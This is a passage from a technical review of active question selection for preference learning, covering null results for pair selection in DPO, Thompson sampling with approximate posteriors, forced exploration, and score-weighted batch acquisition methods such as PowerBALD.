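Their examples show how random selection can waste a question. When asked whether a comment was positive or negative, the model produced the replies "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a choice between these reveals almost nothing about what the person wants. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral." A random pair drawn from 16 replies will sometimes be near-duplicates, and a rough posterior is enough to avoid them.

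### Studies that found no gain

Null results for language models go back at least to 2022. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving fine-tuned an ensemble of reward models and found that questions chosen using the ensemble did no better than random ones. They suggested that the members were too similar because they were all fine-tuned from the same pretrained model.

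A more recent null result tested a different kind of selection. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, worked with online direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. Their selector first kept the prompts for which the model's replies had the highest entropy. Among those, it chose the pairs with the largest margin in implicit reward, defined as

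$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started from.

This selector did not use a posterior over reward functions. The entropy of the replies reflects how varied the model's writing is, which can be high even when the person's preferences are well known. A large margin means the model already predicts the answer confidently. Information-gain selection also favors confident predictions, but only when plausible reward functions predict different answers, and a single model gives only one prediction. The study is therefore direct evidence about entropy and margins, but only indirect evidence about information gain.

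Oh and colleagues trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters on tasks covering harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions. Automated judges supplied the preferences and compared the trained model with its starting point. Selection brought no consistent improvement in win rate. On harmlessness with GPT-5-mini as the judge, Qwen3-1.7B won 85 per cent of comparisons after training on random pairs and 66 per cent after training on selected ones. A full cycle of generating replies, selecting pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds with the selector and 9 without it, about 20 times as long. (Slow selection is not inevitable. For Zhou and Biyik's Kalman filter, a complete run took 12.1 minutes with chosen questions and 9.9 with random ones.)

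The selector seemed to prevent some training runs from collapsing. The table gives average results for Gemma-2B on harmlessness, with the change in accuracy on general benchmarks in percentage points.

| Judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, selected | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 0.55 | 0.76 | −9.55 | +0.06 |
| DeBERTa | 0.79 | 0.97 | −12.35 | −0.39 |
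| Skywork | 0.74 | 0.73 | +0.30 | +0.23 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.69 | 0.65 | +0.33 | +0.79 |

These averages cover three seeds each, and the accuracy loss of 9.55 points has a standard deviation of 15.90, roughly what you would see if one run had collapsed and the other two had been fine. Llama-3.2-3B shows the same pattern with the DeBERTa judge, losing 11.5 points with random pairs and 0.9 with selected ones, even though Oh and colleagues say the benefit was much smaller for stronger models.

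Win rate is a poor guide in such cases. In one example with Gemma-2B and the Beaver judge, the average reply shrank from 206 characters to zero by step 500, yet the win rate rose above 70 per cent because the judge favoured empty replies. A hedge that prevents this kind of collapse may be valuable for keeping training stable, rather than for providing information about what a person wants.

### Explaining the null results

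The direct way to test whether a poor posterior explains a small gain from choosing questions is to change only the posterior, as Foong and colleagues did for regression. The closest equivalent for preferences is the comparison by Zhou and Biyik. Dropout had the lowest score with chosen questions and gained nothing from choosing, which fits this explanation. The Kalman filter is harder to explain this way, because it had the highest score and also gained almost nothing.

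A system that selects many questions before seeing any answers may pick near-copies of the same question. Melo and colleagues designed their method, BAL-PM, to avoid this. Redundancy within a batch cannot explain the results for dropout and the Kalman filter, because Zhou and Biyik updated the posterior after every answer. Selection with dropout might still have picked similar questions in a row, since duplicated data does not necessarily reduce dropout's uncertainty.

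Oh and colleagues argue that a selector has little to improve because a modern language model needs only slight steering and its own replies already provide varied, relevant comparisons. They did not test this by changing the pool of comparisons. The small gains of the two best posteriors in the robot tasks fit this explanation, but the near-duplicate replies that Asghari and colleagues found count against it, at least for some prompts.

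Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that infomax fell behind because it can choose questions that reveal a lot about the reward but do little to improve the system's final choices. For example, it can go on refining its estimate of a reply that it already rates as poor. Infomax and Thompson sampling relied on the same kind of ensemble, and Thompson sampling did very well with it, so the ensemble cannot have been useless. A poor posterior may still be part of the explanation, though, because Thompson sampling may tolerate the ensemble's errors better. Infomax may also suit the later system better, where the replies come from a model that keeps improving and fewer of them are hopeless.

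Zhou and Biyik's study can separate the most explanations of these studies. It varies both the posterior and the scoring rule, keeps the pool the same and asks one question at a time. It lacks a near-exact posterior over the whole network and a pool whose quality the researchers control. With a linear reward over a few features, researchers could sample the posterior almost exactly and then fill half the pool with pairs of nearly identical options. The average gain of a random question would fall by about half, while selection with a sound posterior would skip the useless pairs and lose almost nothing. If information-gain selection beat random questions only after the pool changed, the original pool caused the null result. The approximate posterior caused it if selection helped on the original pool with the near-exact posterior but not with the approximate one.

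## Which posterior errors extra exploration can repair

Random questions protect against a bad posterior only if the answers would correct its error. Phan and colleagues worked out when this is the case for Thompson sampling in a bandit. Random choices can correct a posterior that misses the best option, but not one that keeps giving a bad option too much probability whatever the data show.

### Missing regions and excess mass

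The analysis rests on a family of error measures. If the exact posterior has density $p$ and the approximate posterior has density $q$, the alpha-divergence between them is

$$D_\alpha(p, q) = \frac{1}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}\left(1 - \int q(x)\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right]^{\alpha} dx\right).$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The analyst chooses $\alpha$, which determines which errors count most. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the divergence becomes the Kullback-Leibler divergence $\int p \ln (p/q)$. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, it becomes $\int q \ln (q/p)$, which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence with the distributions swapped.

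Suppose there are two options, and the only question is which is better. The table gives the divergence for two mistaken beliefs about one option.

| Error | Exact chance that it is best | Approximate chance | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing region | 0.5 | 0 | infinite | 0.69 |
| Excess mass | 0.000001 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 6.2 |

The penalty for a missing region is unbounded when $\alpha \geq 1$, and the penalty for excess mass is unbounded when $\alpha \leq 0$. In the second case, the 6.2 in the table keeps growing as the exact probability falls towards zero. Both penalties are bounded when $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1.

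*Divergence measures and message passing* (Minka, 2005) gives an example in which the target is a row of 100 identical Gaussians that form a plateau. The single Gaussian with the smallest divergence at $\alpha = 0$ is only as wide as one of the 100. At $\alpha = 1$, the best Gaussian matches the mean and variance of the whole plateau. Variational inference usually minimises the divergence at $\alpha = 0$, so it tends to miss parts of the target.

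### Excess mass that data cannot remove

Theorem 1 of Phan and colleagues applies when option A is better than option B but the prior gives B some chance of being better. For any $\alpha$ above 0 and any limit on the $\alpha$-divergence, however small, some approximate posterior stays within the limit in every round but still makes the learner pick B with at least a fixed positive probability forever, so regret grows linearly.

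To construct it, they divide the exact density by a number $r$ slightly above 1 wherever A is better, and move the freed probability to the region where B is better. If the exact posterior gives A a probability $\pi_A$ of being best, the approximation gives it $\pi_A / r$, which never exceeds $1/r$. Thompson sampling therefore picks B at least $1 - 1/r$ of the time. At $\alpha = 1$ the divergence is at most $\ln r$, so an error limit of $\varepsilon$ allows $r = e^{\varepsilon}$. If A is better by $\Delta$ on average, the learner can lose at least

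$$\Delta\,(1 - e^{-\varepsilon})$$

per round. An $r$ of 1.05 keeps the divergence below 0.05, and the learner picks B at least 4.8 per cent of the time.

As data accumulate, $\pi_A$ approaches 1 but the approximation approaches only $1/r$, so more data do not help. Even if the learner uses this approximation in a tenth of the rounds and a perfect rule in the rest, its regret grows linearly.

The approximation has to distort the exact posterior more and more to keep this up. With $r = 1.05$, it multiplies B's probability by 49 when the exact posterior puts it at one in a thousand, and by about 48,000 at one in a million. In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2019), the conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer objected that the existence of one bad mapping does not rule out low regret. After the authors replied, the reviewer accepted the theorem as a worst case. Among common approximations,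 dropout may come closest to this worst case, because it can keep giving an option a fair chance after the exact posterior has nearly ruled it out.

### An option the learner never tries

Theorem 2 covers any $\alpha$ below 1. Here the approximation assigns zero probability to the region where A is better and rescales the rest, so the learner picks B in every round. If $z$ is the exact probability that B is better, the divergence at $\alpha = 0$ is $\ln(1/z)$, or about 0.11 when $z$ is 0.9.

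For the error to stay this small, $z$ must not fall, even though B is worse and the learner tries it all the time. Phan and colleagues ensure this by choosing a prior under which B's average reward is independent of the difference between A and B. The learner then finds out how good B is by trying it, but learns nothing about the difference, so $z$ never changes. Under a different prior, lower-than-expected rewards from B could make A look better. Then $z$ would fall, and for $\alpha$ at or below 0 the error could grow without bound.

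The robot that compares slow motions with slower ones has a similar problem, because every answer is consistent with both explanations it needs to distinguish.

*Kernel-based guarantees for nonlinear parametric models in Bayesian optimization* (2026) contains a decomposition that helps explain the trap. Let $f$ be the true reward function and $g$ the one the learner has drawn. The learner picks $x_t$, the option that is best under $g$, while $x^*$ is the best under $f$. Its loss in that round is at most

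$$\big[f(x^*) - g(x^*)\big] + \big[g(x_t) - f(x_t)\big].$$

The learner observes rewards for the option it picks, so data can correct the error in the second bracket. Nothing corrects the error in the first bracket if the learner never tries the best option. With an exact posterior, $f(x^*)$ and $g(x_t)$ have the same expected value, so controlling the error at the chosen option is enough.

### Why a few random choices are enough

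Theorem 3 gives a repair for errors that are bounded at some $\alpha \le 0$. In round $t$, the learner picks an option uniformly at random with probability $p_t$, and otherwise samples from the approximate posterior. The probabilities $p_t$ must tend to zero, but their sum must be infinite. A rate of $1/t$ meets both conditions and gives, on average, about 7 random choices in the first thousand rounds and 14 in the first million. A rate of $1/t^2$ fails the second condition, since it gives fewer than two random choices on average over all rounds. With a suitable $p_t$, regret is sub-linear for any number of options and any fixed bound on the error, however large.

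The proof begins with the exact posterior. The random choices make the learner try every option infinitely often, and *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification* (Russo, 2016) proves that the exact posterior then puts all its probability on the best one. Trying every option infinitely often is also necessary, because an option that the learner stops trying keeps some probability of being the best, which finite evidence cannot remove. *Fixed-Confidence Guarantees for Bayesian Best-Arm Identification* (2019) makes the same point for Gaussian rewards. With a flat prior, the posterior variance after $n$ tries is the noise variance divided by $n$, which stays above zero if $n$ stops growing.

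The approximate posterior must then follow the exact one. Suppose the exact probability that any wrong option is best has fallen to $\delta$, while the approximation still picks a wrong option with probability $q$. The divergence at $\alpha = 0$ is at least $q \ln(1/\delta) - \ln 2$. If it has to stay below $\varepsilon$, then

$$q < \frac{\varepsilon + \ln 2}{\ln (1/\delta)}.$$

As $\delta$ goes to zero, $q$ and the share of random choices do too, so the average loss per round falls to zero. For $\alpha$ above 0, $q$ need not go to zero, because the penalty for excess mass is bounded and the approximation can keep $q$ high.

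The inequality also shows how slow the repair can be. With $\varepsilon = 2$ and $\delta$ at one in a million, the learner may still pick a wrong option 19 per cent of the time. Halving that figure requires a $\delta$ of one in a trillion. The theorem guarantees that the average loss eventually goes to zero, but gives no rate.

### Two options and a misleading prior

Phan and colleagues illustrate both kinds of error with a small simulation of two options, A and B. A's rewards average 0.6 and B's average 0.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. The prior ranks them in the wrong order, with means of 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B and standard deviations of 0.5. In every round, they computed the exact posterior and multiplied its covariance by $4.5^2$ to widen it or by $0.3^2$ to narrow it before sampling. The widened posterior has a divergence of about 2 at $\alpha = 1$, and the narrowed posterior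 has a divergence of 1.5 at $\alpha = 0$.

One can calculate how often each version picks A, the better option:

| Situation | Exact | Too wide | Too narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 13% | 40% | 0.008% |
| B's average known to be 0.5, A still untried | 21% | 43% | 0.4% |

Even when B's value is known exactly, the narrow sampler tries A only about once in 260 rounds. Over 1,000 runs of 100 rounds, both samplers had more regret than exact Thompson sampling. The narrow sampler mostly picked B, and at the end the exact posterior computed from its data was still uncertain about which option was better. The wide sampler also picked B too often, but its data were enough to show that A was better.

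Adding random choices at a rate of $1/t$, about five per run, lowered the narrow sampler's regret but did not help the wide one. To find out why, Phan and colleagues had samplers choose using posteriors built on another sampler's data. The wide sampler did no better with data from exact Thompson sampling, and exact Thompson sampling did as well with the wide sampler's data as with its own. So the wide sampler collected good data but chose badly. The narrow sampler did much better with data from exact Thompson sampling, so its problem was the data it collected.

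This distinction is important for preference queries, where only the data matter. In this example, the error that exploration could not repair did no visible harm to the data.

A NeurIPS reviewer doubted that a reasonable method, such as bootstrapping, would get the posterior so badly wrong. But Foong and colleagues measured overconfidence by a factor of ten between clusters of data, which is larger than the narrowing here. The reviewer would have preferred to widen the prior, so that the extra width fades as data arrive.

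### Fifty options

The larger simulation had 50 options with strongly correlated average rewards, noise with a variance of 1, and 3,000 rounds. Phan and colleagues tested variational inference and an ensemble of five models, each with and without random choices at a rate of $50/t$. At that rate, the first 50 rounds and about 200 later ones are random, which is 8.5 per cent of all rounds, or about five random tries per option.

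Forced exploration lowered the regret of both methods. Exchanging data led to the same diagnosis as for the narrow sampler. Both methods did much better with data from exact Thompson sampling, and when exact Thompson sampling had to use their data, it did about as badly as they had.

The variational posterior is too narrow here because it treats the options as independent. It gives each one the variance it would have if the values of all the others were known, which is tiny when the options are strongly correlated. For the prior in this simulation, an option's true standard deviation is about 0.58, and the variational one is typically 0.04 or less before any data arrive. (Phan and colleagues describe this Gaussian as the best fit at $\alpha = 1$, but the formula they use gives the best fit at $\alpha = 0$.)

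The theoretical support for the ensemble is weaker. Phan and colleagues argued that Theorem 3 applies to ensembles whose size grows with $\log T$, relying on an analysis by Lu and Van Roy in *Ensemble Sampling* (2017). In *An Analysis of Ensemble Sampling* (2022), Qin, Wen and colleagues found a mistake in that analysis. It considered the choices Thompson sampling would make given the ensemble's history, but counted their regret as if Thompson sampling had also generated that history. The argument about ensembles therefore has the same flaw, although the three theorems do not depend on the mistaken analysis.

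Later work suggests that a large enough ensemble needs no forced exploration. In *Ensemble sampling for linear bandits*, Janz, Litvak and Szepesvári (2023) proved that when rewards are linear in $d$ features, regret over $T$ rounds grows only slightly faster than $\sqrt{T}$ if the number of models is of order $d \log T$. *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling* (2026) improved the bound to match the one for Thompson sampling. With 50 separate options and 3,000 rounds, $d \log T$ is about 400, so these results don't cover an ensemble of five.

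### Uniform widening is milder than the worst case

A posterior can be too wide without having the error that Theorem 1 relies on. The construction behind the theorem reserves a fixed share of probability for the worse option. The wide sampler in the two-option example instead multiplies every exact standard deviation by the same factor, so its standard deviations still shrink with data.

The next table compares how often the two pick the worse option after both options have been tried a given number of times, when each has a divergence of about 2 at $\alpha = 1$. The calculation ignores the prior and assumes that the estimated gap equals the true gap of 0.1.

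| Tries of each option | Exact | Standard deviation × 4.5 | Theorem 1 construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 40% | 88% |
| 100 | 0.02% | 22% | 86% |
| 1,000 | almost never | 0.6% | 86% |

Widening delays convergence, at a considerable cost in regret, but doesn't prevent it. Huang, Lam and Zhang (2024), in *Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits*, give a general condition. If the error has a limit at one $\alpha$ above 1 and also at one below 0, Thompson sampling with linear rewards keeps its usual guarantee of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt{T}$, apart from logarithmic factors. The limits can be of any finite size, and the learner needs no forced exploration. (The same condition works for a Bayesian upper-confidence-bound rule.)

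A Gaussian that is centred correctly but too wide or too narrow by a fixed factor satisfies both limits for values of $\alpha$ close enough to 1 and 0. So a fixed narrowing also causes a delay rather than permanent failure. The narrow sampler in the two-option example would eventually try A, and a few random choices make it do so sooner. However, the reference posterior in this theorem is already wider than the one Bayes' rule gives. *Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling* (Mallick, 2026) analyses such widening as a deliberate choice and also proves sub-linear regret.

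Huang and colleagues tested a diagonal approximation, which ignores correlations much as variational inference does, and found regret similar to that of the exact method. In each round, their learner chose among ten new options generated from 5 to 20 random features. These new options probably gave it the variety that the learner with 50 fixed options had to get from random choices.

### Errors that build on earlier errors

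All these guarantees compare the approximation in each round with the exact posterior for the same data. In the simulations, Phan and colleagues could compute the wide, narrow and variational posteriors directly from the exact one, so an error in one round did not carry over to the next. Real systems don't have the exact posterior, and many update the previous approximation instead, so the error may eventually exceed any fixed limit.

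Suppose the system in the two-weight example shrinks the speed variance by an extra factor of eight after every answer. After three answers about speed, the exact variance is 1, but the system's is 0.004. A fourth answer should move the estimate by 20 per cent of the difference between the predicted and observed answers, but the faulty system moves it by only 0.09 per cent.

Random questions cannot repair a system that hardly responds to evidence any more, even though the answers may provide all the evidence an exact posterior would need. An ensemble that retrains on all the answers after each question is less prone to this problem, because a surprising answer can still change every network.

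### From options to preference questions

For preference questions, the condition that the learner try every option infinitely often becomes a condition on directions. A comparison of two motions reveals something about the weights only along the difference between their features. Near indifference, if the questions so far had feature differences $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and the prior covariance was $\Sigma_0$, the exact posterior has a precision matrix of roughly

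$$V_n = \Sigma_0^{-1} + \tfrac14 \sum_{i=1}^n x_i x_i^\top.$$

All uncertainty about the weights disappears only if the smallest eigenvalue of $V_n$ grows without limit, so the system must keep asking about every direction. With 15 features, it can do this using 15 suitable pairs, even in a pool of 150,000.

Asking many different questions is not enough if they all test the same combination of weights. Suppose every question compares a motion with another that is one unit slower and has one more unit of clearance. The answers can reveal only how far the weight on clearance exceeds the weight on speed. In the two-weight example, where the variances start at 4 and 1, both level off at 0.8 however many of these questions the system asks. A question comparing a slower motion with one that has more clearance would reduce them further. As before, only combinations that affect the robot's eventual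 choices matter.

It must also be uncertain how the person will answer. At a reward gap of 10, a Bradley-Terry answer carries about 1/5,500 of the Fisher information of an answer at indifference. Asking such questions forever formally satisfies the condition, but the system would learn almost nothing from any realistic number of them.

In any case, Theorem 3 gives no guarantee for realistic numbers of questions. Participants in the vibration study answered 40 questions each, and a rate of $1/t$ would make about four of those random. The theorem gives no guarantee even after four thousand random questions.

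Low regret doesn't mean that the learner knows much about the alternatives. Russo points out that Thompson sampling eventually spends almost all its effort on the option that looks best, and needs a huge number of measurements to confirm that the others are worse. In a bandit, the share of random choices, $p_t$, has to shrink because every random choice sacrifices reward. A preference learner that asks a random question loses only the information that a better question would have brought, so $p_t$ doesn't need to shrink to zero.

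## Mixing in random questions

The simplest way to add random questions is to draw each question uniformly from the pool with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise ask the one with the highest score. Bandit researchers call this epsilon-greedy selection. In a pool of $N$ questions, every question then has at least an $\varepsilon/N$ chance of being asked each time, however low its score. The probability $\varepsilon$ can stay fixed or shrink as answers come in, as it does under the $1/t$ schedule in Phan and colleagues' theorem. If it shrinks, each question's minimum chance falls over time but stays above zero.

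Score-weighted sampling does without the coin. In Kirsch and Gal (2021), in *PowerEvaluationBALD*, the version called PowerBALD draws question $Q$ with probability

$$P(Q) = \frac{\hat I(Q)^{\kappa}}{\sum_{Q'} \hat I(Q')^{\kappa}},$$

where $\hat I$ is the estimated information gain. With $\kappa = 0$ the draw is uniform, and with a very large $\kappa$ it almost always picks the top question. A follow-up by Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Batch Acquisition for Deep Active Learning*, adds two variants. Softmax sampling makes the probability proportional to $e^{\kappa \hat I(Q)}$, and soft-rank sampling makes it proportional to $r^{-\kappa}$, where $r$ is the question's place in the ranking.

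PowerBALD never asks a question that scores zero. If all five networks in an ensemble have wrongly learned that the person likes slowness, the question that would expose the mistake scores zero. Kirsch and colleagues exclude such questions deliberately because they treat a zero score as a guarantee that a question is uninformative, which is true only if the posterior is right. Softmax and soft-rank sampling give every question some chance of being asked, but a large $\kappa$ can make that chance negligible.

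The table shows the difference in the two-weight example. It gives the expected information gain from the next question, in bits, under the exact posterior. In the last two columns, the approximate posterior gives speed a variance of 0.5 or 0.004 instead of 4.

| Selection rule | Posterior right | Speed variance 0.5 | Speed variance 0.004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain selection | 0.500 | 0.161 | 0.161 |
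| 20% random share | 0.466 | 0.195 | 0.195 |
| Power, $\kappa = 1$ | 0.417 | 0.278 | 0.162 |
| Power, $\kappa = 8$ | 0.500 | 0.163 | 0.161 |
| Soft-rank, $\kappa = 1$ | 0.387 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Softmax, $\kappa = 1$ | 0.359 | 0.324 | 0.317 |

Power sampling with $\kappa = 1$ protects well against the milder error, because the speed question still scores about half as much as the clearance question. Its protection almost disappears under the severe error, while the random share gives the same protection against both. Soft-rank sampling uses only the order of the scores, so it is unaffected by how far the speed question's score falls below the clearance question's. But in a pool of 10,000 questions, soft-rank sampling with $\kappa = 1$ selects the top question only about one time in ten. Softmax sampling with $\kappa = 1$ chooses between the speed and clearance questions with nearly equal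 probability, because scores between 0 and 1 bit barely differ once exponentiated.

### What a random share costs

For a random share, both the cost when right and the benefit when wrong are proportional to $\varepsilon$, so $\varepsilon$ drops out of the break-even probability:

$$\pi^* = \frac{I_p(Q_p) - \bar I_p}{I_p(Q_p) - I_p(Q_q)}.$$

In the example this is 50 per cent, whatever the share of random questions. So, judged one question at a time, there is no reason to use a mixture, because if asking some random questions helps, asking only random questions helps more.

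The benefit of mixing in random questions appears over many questions. Suppose the approximation is stuck and scores the speed question near zero however the person answers. Plain selection then uses 20 questions on clearance, which can yield 1.29 bits in total. If 4 of the 20 are random, about 2 of them concern speed, and the total rises to 2.02 bits.

If the posterior is accurate, the system can learn at most 2.64 bits from 20 questions, by asking 12 about speed and 8 about clearance. Making four of the questions random doesn't lower this maximum, because the system can choose the other 16 to reach the same split. Mixing in random questions reduced the information gained from the first question by 0.034 bits, but it doesn't reduce the total over the series.

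That result depends on a pool in which every question is worth asking. Add 98 useless questions to the two useful ones, and all four random questions will usually be useless:

| 20 questions, total bits | Sound posterior, useful pool | Stuck posterior, useful pool | Sound posterior, 98% useless | Stuck posterior, 98% useless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain selection | 2.64 | 1.29 | 2.64 | 1.29 |
| 4 of 20 random | 2.64 | 2.02 | 2.39 | 1.16 |

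Now the random questions lose information whether the posterior is right or wrong. Every question still has a minimum chance of being asked, but with a 20 per cent random share, that chance is only 1 in 500 each time for the speed question. If a fraction $w$ of the pool would expose an error, $n$ random questions all miss it with probability $(1-w)^n$. A 20 per cent share of 40 questions is 8 random ones. They all miss the error 43 per cent of the time if a tenth of the pool would expose it, and 92 per cent of the time if only a hundredth would.

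So it helps to filter the pool before drawing random questions from it, as long as the filter doesn't use the posterior. Dropping pairs whose two options are nearly identical is safe, since no smoothly varying reward function would make them informative. This raises the average gain of a random question, which reduces the loss from mixing in random questions and increases the benefit.

Power sampling handles a bad pool much better, because it never picks questions that score zero. But estimated scores are rarely exactly zero. If sampling noise gives each of the 98 useless questions a score of 0.01, power sampling with $\kappa = 1$ picks a useless question 60 per cent of the time, even when the posterior is right. With $\kappa = 8$ it almost never does, but it is then nearly the same as plain selection.

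### Early or late

Over 40 questions, making question $t$ random with probability $1/t$ gives about as many random questions as a fixed share of 11 per cent, but it places most of them early. On average, 2.9 fall in the first ten questions and 0.7 in the last twenty.

Random questions are most useful early on if the learner hasn't yet found the region worth asking about. *The True Sample Complexity of Active Learning*, by Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman, gives an example. A learner has to find an interval on a line, such as the range of speeds a person finds acceptable, by asking about single points. It draws points at random until one falls inside the interval, which gives it a starting point for a binary search for each end. If the interval covers a tenth of the line, this takes about ten random draws. Further random draws add little after that.

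Kirsch and Gal similarly suggest starting score-weighted sampling with $\kappa$ near zero and raising it as answers accumulate. They think this could especially help a learner that starts with no answers.

Reducing the share of random questions over time gives weak protection against an approximation whose errors compound. By the time the posterior is badly overconfident, the system has almost stopped asking random questions. A fixed share of random questions keeps supplying evidence, which helps as long as the posterior still responds to it.

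### Alternating between random and chosen questions

There is a neat argument for making every second question random. Suppose plain selection would need $n_S$ answers to reach some target accuracy, and random questions would need $n_R$. Nobody knows in advance which number is smaller. A system that alternates has, after $2\min(n_S, n_R)$ questions, as many answers of the better kind as that strategy needed by itself. So it needs at most about twice as many labels as the better of the two pure strategies. With a random share of $\varepsilon$ instead of a half, the limit becomes

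$$\min\left(\frac{n_R}{\varepsilon},\; \frac{n_S}{1-\varepsilon}\right).$$

Making 20 per cent of the questions random requires at most 1.25 times as many labels as plain selection, or five times as many as asking only random questions, whichever is fewer.

Alternating between selected and random questions can take twice as many labels as the better of the two would alone, which is worthwhile when selection either works extremely well or fails. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) gives the standard example of finding a threshold on a line with noiseless labels. Reaching an error of $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\epsilon$ random labels, but binary search needs only about $\log(1/\epsilon)$. For an error of 1 per cent, that is about 100 labels against 7. Alternating takes 14 if the search works and 200 if it doesn't, whereas a failed search alone might never reach that error. In several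 of the preference studies, selection saved only 10 or 40 per cent of the labels. A designer who expects savings of that size would do better to ask only random questions than to alternate, because doubling the number of labels outweighs the saving.

The argument also has a gap. It counts answers, but the system has to turn those answers into one reward model, and half of them are of the worse kind. Either the extra answers must do no harm, or the system must fit two models and be able to tell which is better. (There is a smaller gap too. In a shared posterior, the random answers change which questions the selector picks next, so the chosen half is not quite what plain selection would have asked.)

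#### Extra answers can hurt

With an exact posterior and a correct model, an extra answer cannot make predictions worse on average, but this guarantee does not hold for fitted models. *Margin-based sampling in high dimensions* (Țifrea, Clarysse and Yang, 2022) studies logistic regression, which the Bradley-Terry model reduces to when the reward is linear. Its selector always chooses the item closest to the current decision boundary for labeling. For preference queries, that would be the pair whose estimated rewards are closest.

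When features far outnumber labels, labeling the items nearest the decision boundary provably gives a worse model than labeling randomly chosen items, even if the labels contain no noise and the selector knows the true boundary. Items near the boundary differ little in the relevant feature but a great deal in hundreds of irrelevant ones, so the fitted model relies too much on the irrelevant ones. Knowing the true boundary makes the model worse, because the selector then picks items even closer to it.

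Țifrea and colleagues tested this on 15 data sets with more than 100 features each, starting from 6 random labels. On most of them, random selection was more likely to do better than margin-based selection over a broad range of budgets. Margin-based selection improved markedly when they removed the quarter or half of the items closest to the boundary. Starting with a larger random set also narrowed the gap. An epsilon-greedy mixture did not close the gap, and purely random labeling still did better for a large fraction of the budgets.

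These comparisons hold the number of labels fixed, but the alternation argument fails only if $n$ random answers plus $n$ chosen ones are worse than the $n$ random answers alone. The leading terms of the bounds show that this happens in the extreme case where the chosen items lie exactly on the boundary. There, the model trained on all the answers relies on irrelevant features about 1.4 times as heavily as the one trained on only the random half.

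A reward head with 512 parameters and 40 answers is well inside the regime the theorem covers. But information-gain selection differs from margin-based selection in that it avoids pairs that every plausible reward function rates as nearly equal, and the pairs it chooses may well have wide gaps under the true reward. The result is a reason for caution about pooling the answers, but it doesn't show that pooling usually fails.

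#### Telling which model is better

The other way to close the gap is to train two separate learners, one only on answers to random questions and the other only on answers to the questions it chose, and pick the better model at the end. Balcan and colleagues analysed a similar procedure in a more general setting, with many learners running in parallel, each for a different class of possible answers. The procedure uses half of the labels to train the learners and the other half to compare them. For each pair of learners, it requests labels for items on which their models disagree and counts each model's mistakes. It returns the model whose highest mistake count in any comparison is lowest.

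The guarantee is looser than a factor of two. The procedure may need $4i^2$ times as many labels as the $i$-th learner would need for half the error and half the chance of failure, which is 4 times as many for the first learner on the list and 16 times for the second. Comparing learners also takes many labels. For two learners and a 10 per cent chance of failure, the proof requires 316 labels per comparison, and the procedure would not start a second learner until it had a budget of 2,528 labels. A preference study with 40 questions per person is too small to use this procedure.

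In practice, a rough comparison takes far fewer questions. When two reward models predict different answers to a question, the person's answer agrees with exactly one of them. If the better model is right on 70 per cent of such questions, ten of them are enough to identify it about 90 per cent of the time. Ten questions is still a large share of a budget of 40, and the system also loses the benefit of learning from all its answers together. The factor of two therefore works as a rule of thumb for large budgets, but with small ones, choosing between the models can easily do more harm than picking the wrong strategy would.

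### Score-weighted sampling in batches

Most of the evidence on PowerBALD comes from work on choosing questions in batches, not from work on wrong posteriors. When retraining is slow or many people answer in parallel, a system has to choose a whole batch of questions before it sees any of the answers. The obvious method, top-K selection, takes the $K$ questions with the highest scores. *BatchBALD* (Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal, 2019) found that this picks redundant questions and sometimes does worse than random selection. The paper's alternative, also called BatchBALD, scores the batch jointly, so a near-copy of a question already in the batch adds little to the score. The joint calculation becomes very slow as batches grow.

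Score-weighted sampling is a substitute that takes little compute. It treats each query's current score as a noisy estimate of its score after the rest of the batch has been answered. The system adds random noise to each score, or to its logarithm, and selects the $K$ highest. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, this is equivalent to drawing $K$ queries without replacement with softmax or power probabilities, respectively.

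Kirsch and colleagues tested how quickly scores become outdated on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. They started with 20 labels and acquired more one at a time. After about 50 acquisitions, the ranking within the top 1 per cent of items was negatively correlated with the original ranking, presumably because the model had already seen similar images. They also tried selecting with frozen scores. When they started from 20 labels, accuracy fell behind that of selection with updated scores after about 20 more labels. Making 50 selections from frozen scores did not visibly reduce accuracy when they started from 120 labels, at which point the model was already 93 per cent accurate.

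They then compared selection methods on several image data sets and one on infant health, using dropout to approximate the posterior in the image experiments. BADGE, in the table, uses clustering to build a diverse batch.

| Data | Batch size | Result for power sampling with $\kappa = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, each repeated four times with slight noise | 10 (BatchBALD 5, BADGE 20) | Clearly better than top-K, better than BADGE, almost level with BatchBALD |
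| Traffic camera images | 100 | Level with BADGE, slightly better than top-K, much better than random |
| Synthetic characters with a rare subgroup | 100 | Level with BADGE, slightly better than top-K |
| Synthetic characters with a misleading colour | 100 | No clear difference from top-K or BADGE |
| Infant health, estimating treatment effects | 10 | Better than both top-K and random |

With $\kappa$ tuned to 8, power sampling beat BatchBALD on the repeated digits. Choosing 10 items from a pool of 10,000 took 0.2 seconds with power sampling and 566 seconds with BatchBALD. Choosing 500 still took 0.2 seconds with power sampling, but more than eight hours with BatchBALD. In the journal version of the study, *Stochastic Batch Acquisition*, Kirsch et al. (2023) ask when the computationally intensive batch methods are worth using at all.

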